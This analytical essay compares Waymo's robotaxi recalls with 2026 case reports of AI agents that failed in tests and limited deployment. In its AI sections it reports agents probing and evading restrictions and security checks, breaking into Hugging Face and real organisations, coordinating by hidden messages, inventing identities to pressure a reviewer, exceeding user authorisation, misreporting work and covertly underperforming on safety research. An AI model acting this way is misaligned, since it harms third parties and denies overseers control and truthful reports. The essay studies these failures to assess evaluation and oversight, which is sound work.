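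Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around such buses in October 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter in which Austin's school district listed 19 illegal passes. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five of the passes came after Waymo had told the district that it had fixed the software. Waymo then filed a recall, but a year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the remedy was in place.

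A stopped school bus is a hard case, but a common one on school days. Such buses were also within the operational design domain, since the cars met them on streets where they were already carrying passengers. Waymo had run a public service in Phoenix since 2020, so its cars must have met many school buses before Austin complained. The earlier software may have handled them better, or the cars may have made the same mistake in other cities where nobody was recording it.

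None of those 19 passes would count in a crash rate, because the car hit nobody. A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 does count, because a Waymo car hit a child. The company says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The crash caused minor injuries, and federal investigators are still examining it.

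On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It slowed down but drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports the regulator's estimate that all 3,791 recalled cars had the same fault, since they ran the same kind of software.

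The software had recognised the water, so its developers had evidently made some preparation for standing water. Waymo described the fault as specific to higher-speed roads. Testing could therefore have covered standing water and 40 mph roads separately without trying the combination that failed. Waymo's weather limits had allowed the car to be there, and the company tightened them the same day. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that it also kept its San Antonio service closed. These steps kept cars away from floods, but only the permanent repair would change how a car responded to one. Waymo was still working on that repair when the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) appeared in mid-May.

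Waymo's crash rates are based on miles driven on surface streets, so they don't cover closed freeway lanes. As is usual, Waymo carried its own employees on freeways first, starting in Phoenix in January 2024, and it admitted public riders in November 2025. By June 2026, its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* notes that some had passed signs saying the ramp was closed. This suggests that a fault can carry over from one city to another as easily as a low crash rate can.

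Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May while it worked on the problem. It resumed the service in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the new recall documents, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. In a separate case, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

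California's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide. Waymo's first fix had not solved the problem. It is unknown whether the fix made the problem less frequent, because a comparison would need the freeway mileage before and after the fix.

The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. The robotaxi stopped at an officer's hand signal, but something then blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May and adds that the car rolled forward into a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. Waymo did not begin sending out the update until mid-September. The car had responded correctly to the signal, so it would have passed a test that ended once it stopped.

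During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, although every car was on a street it was allowed to use. A power cut can darken the traffic lights across a whole district, so many cars face the same difficulty at once. A small test fleet would not have shown this problem. The crash comparisons include a stopped robotaxi only if another vehicle hits it, so they leave out most of the harm from blocked streets.

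### What earlier driving could have revealed

Waymo's earlier service was a much better guide to its average crash rate than to these new kinds of failure. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* similarly contrasts the cars' skill in normal conditions with their trouble when something unexpected happens. But "unexpected" describes the police roadblock better than roadworks or school buses, which any driver should expect.

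More faults turn up in a larger fleet, so the growing number of recalls does not by itself show that the cars were getting worse. A 2025 recall over minor collisions with obstacles covered about 1,200 cars, and by November 2026 the recalled fleet had grown to 4,488. Some of the faults were probably too rare to show up in a modest trial. In May 2026 Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week. At that pace, the 11 freeway incidents between 1 October and 9 November are about one in every 260,000 trips of all kinds. If a tenth of trips used a freeway, the rate would be one in 26,000 freeway trips, and a company would need about 78,000 freeway trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

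California now requires 25,000 miles of testing before a company adds a new type of road. At ten miles a trip, that is 2,500 trips, which would have had about a 9% chance of including one such incident. Testers who deliberately drove the cars up to closed ramps could have found the fault much sooner, but only if they had thought to test that situation. School buses, by contrast, are so common that the miles already driven should have been enough to reveal the problem, if someone had checked how the cars behaved around them.

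Most of these failures were mild enough to serve as warnings, which is what supporters of staged deployment hope for. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes, and it could take its cars off freeways within days. Some of this was luck, since the car that the water swept away in San Antonio was empty, while 33 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's crash comparison had passengers.

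## Case reports of AI agents in tests and limited deployment

AI developers publish case reports about their agents, each covering one failure or a cluster of related ones, but nothing comparable to Waymo's mileage data. Several reports from 2026 describe failures that pre-release tests missed or that happened during those tests.

### A model built for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, it misbehaved in ways the existing pre-release tests had not caught.

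In one example, researchers told the model to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Restrictions cut it off from outside websites, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions, found one, and posted. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

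In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised the next one and told the user it had done so. OpenAI points out that a safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a sequence, because each step can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed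 to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

The replay is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to incidents like these. One of the simulated humanoids described earlier passed a similar replay but fell from other starting positions. One of the "minor" actions was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also did not say how many sessions there were in the weeks after access resumed. If there were 300, finding no serious circumvention would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%.

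OpenAI concluded that a test should match real use in both its mix of tasks and how long they run. That amounts to an operational profile that records the length of tasks as well as their type. The public post illustrates why length matters, since a half-hour test would have ended before the model found the weakness. OpenAI also reports that improving a model's results on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This would be direct evidence that a test can predict failures, but OpenAI published no figures.

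### The Hugging Face intrusion

On the day that report appeared, OpenAI's investigators linked unusual activity on the company's own systems to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents broke in during a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness.

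OpenAI had assumed that the agents could reach neither the internet nor each other, and it ran them without the protections it gives customers. Both assumptions failed because the agents could all install software from one shared service, which had its own internet connection and did not keep its users apart. The agents found flaws in the service that let them reach the internet, and they used it to leave each other messages.

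METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructs what followed. One of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched was stuck on an impossible task and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had joined it. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Together they achieved things none could have achieved alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Repeated tests of one agent at a time would not have shown this.

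Most of the trouble came from the hardest tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. A never-solved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one they had solved. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answer the scorer required, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they got it. The attack did not improve their scores.

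OpenAI later found that, before the incident, attempts to probe its systems and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. The milder failures came first, as the argument for staged deployment assumes, but OpenAI did not respond to them in time.

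The incident is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do the same, because the test was less protected than ordinary use. OpenAI afterwards built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises other systems while working on ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. A forecast based on a test without those protections could be far too high for ChatGPT, though it might be about right for another test run in the same way.

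### Real targets in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six, in three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they could get online without breaking out of the test environments. The connection had been left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments.

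Evaluation awareness usually worries testers because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Here the models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise and attacked them for that reason. Three models responded differently as evidence mounted that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation.
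- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with improvement in newer models but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. The earliest happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached had noticed anything before the review.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyberattack exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to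 pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

| | Anthropic's review | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with unauthorised actions | 6 | 10 |
| Share of runs | About 1 in 23,500 | About 1 in 12 |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the affected tests | Open on purpose |

The two shares differ by a factor of about 1,900, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. Anthropic's total covers many different tests, and the company has not published how many of those runs had the faulty connection. The share among runs with that connection could be much higher. AISI's share comes from one very permissive exercise, and in some of its runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

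The rate of unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14% for the overall share (10 of 122), but the true uncertainty is larger. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

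### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of internal test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not publicly identify.

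GPT-6.1 Astra also improved on its predecessor by being less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The long-task model in July was also persistent, which helped it get around restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have outscored its predecessor on a test that counted only finished work.

This is the clearest case of tests stopping a release before users could be harmed. But nobody can check whether the forecast was right, because the model never reached those users. It might have caused serious trouble, or OpenAI's other safeguards might have contained it.

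OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, so Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

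### The dispute over learning from incidents

OpenAI considers the case described in the July report on the long-task model a success for limited deployment, because it found the failures while few people had access, paused, and fixed what it could before allowing more use. OpenAI also turns repeatable failures into tests that it uses to track later models, according to HeadTopics' Japanese-language summary, *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*. OpenAI accepts that it must still compare even a broad set of tests with behaviour on real tasks.

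Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for the pause and for publishing the details, but he objects to what it fixed. He thinks gradual deployment can work if developers use early failures to find the underlying problem, but not if they "patch the marginal issue over and over". In his view, the underlying problem is that the model prioritizes finishing its task over following its instructions and the user's evident wishes. He had hoped the replay would show that the model now rarely attempted misaligned actions, but OpenAI instead reported that its safeguards caught more of them.

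The outage in July is good evidence for his objection. OpenAI blocked the route it knew about, rebuilt the shared service and resumed testing, but agents regained internet access on the day of the rebuild. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also began to reward models in training for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. These changes do address causes, but OpenAI has not shown how much they reduce the model's own attempts.

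Mowshowitz also objects that developers learn only from the failures they can see. The long-task model got past its restrictions to post finished work in public, where people were bound to notice. If a model did the same for another purpose, he argues, its developer might never find out. He also thinks developers have been lucky to get so many warnings before anything went catastrophically wrong. Limited deployment gives a developer time to correct a failure only if the first serious one is recoverable.

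A later case partly supports him. His *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* discusses OpenAI's finding that the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles during AI safety research. The company's monitors did not flag this as misalignment, but researchers using the model noticed it. They then built a coding test with matched tasks. The model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as improving capabilities.

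So people can find a failure that the automatic monitors miss. These users were experts who could tell that a reported obstacle was false, but an ordinary customer might have believed the model. Marcus Williams, one of the OpenAI researchers, saw no evidence of a deliberate strategy and thought the model might regard the tasks as dubious without wanting to refuse openly. But he warned that misalignment may become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms.

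### Why case reports give no failure rate

To find out how often tests miss serious failures, we would need to know what happened after every test. Case reports cover only some of the outcomes:

| Test result | What follows | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem found | Developer fixes it or holds the model back | Seldom; GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception |
| No problem found | No serious failure | Almost never |
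| No problem found | A failure that someone notices | Sometimes |
| No problem found | A failure that nobody notices | No |

Outsiders cannot tell from case reports how often agents that pass their tests later fail seriously, because developers do not publish how many internal trials and limited releases they run. Suppose developers publish ten cases of such failures. The failure rate would be at least 50% if 20 deployments had passed their tests, but could be as low as 0.5% if 2,000 had.

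The number of failures is uncertain too. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving, and most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The count also depends on what companies disclose. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new OpenAI disclosure policy, so a rise in published incidents that month would not necessarily mean that agents were behaving worse. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

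Outside investigators could supply some of the missing numbers if they had enough access. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Earlier incidents in training were outside their remit. One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data and count how often similar incidents occurred there.

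OpenAI has agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. If the four organisations publish how many runs they examined along with the failures they found, outsiders will be able to compare that total with Anthropic's 141,006 runs.
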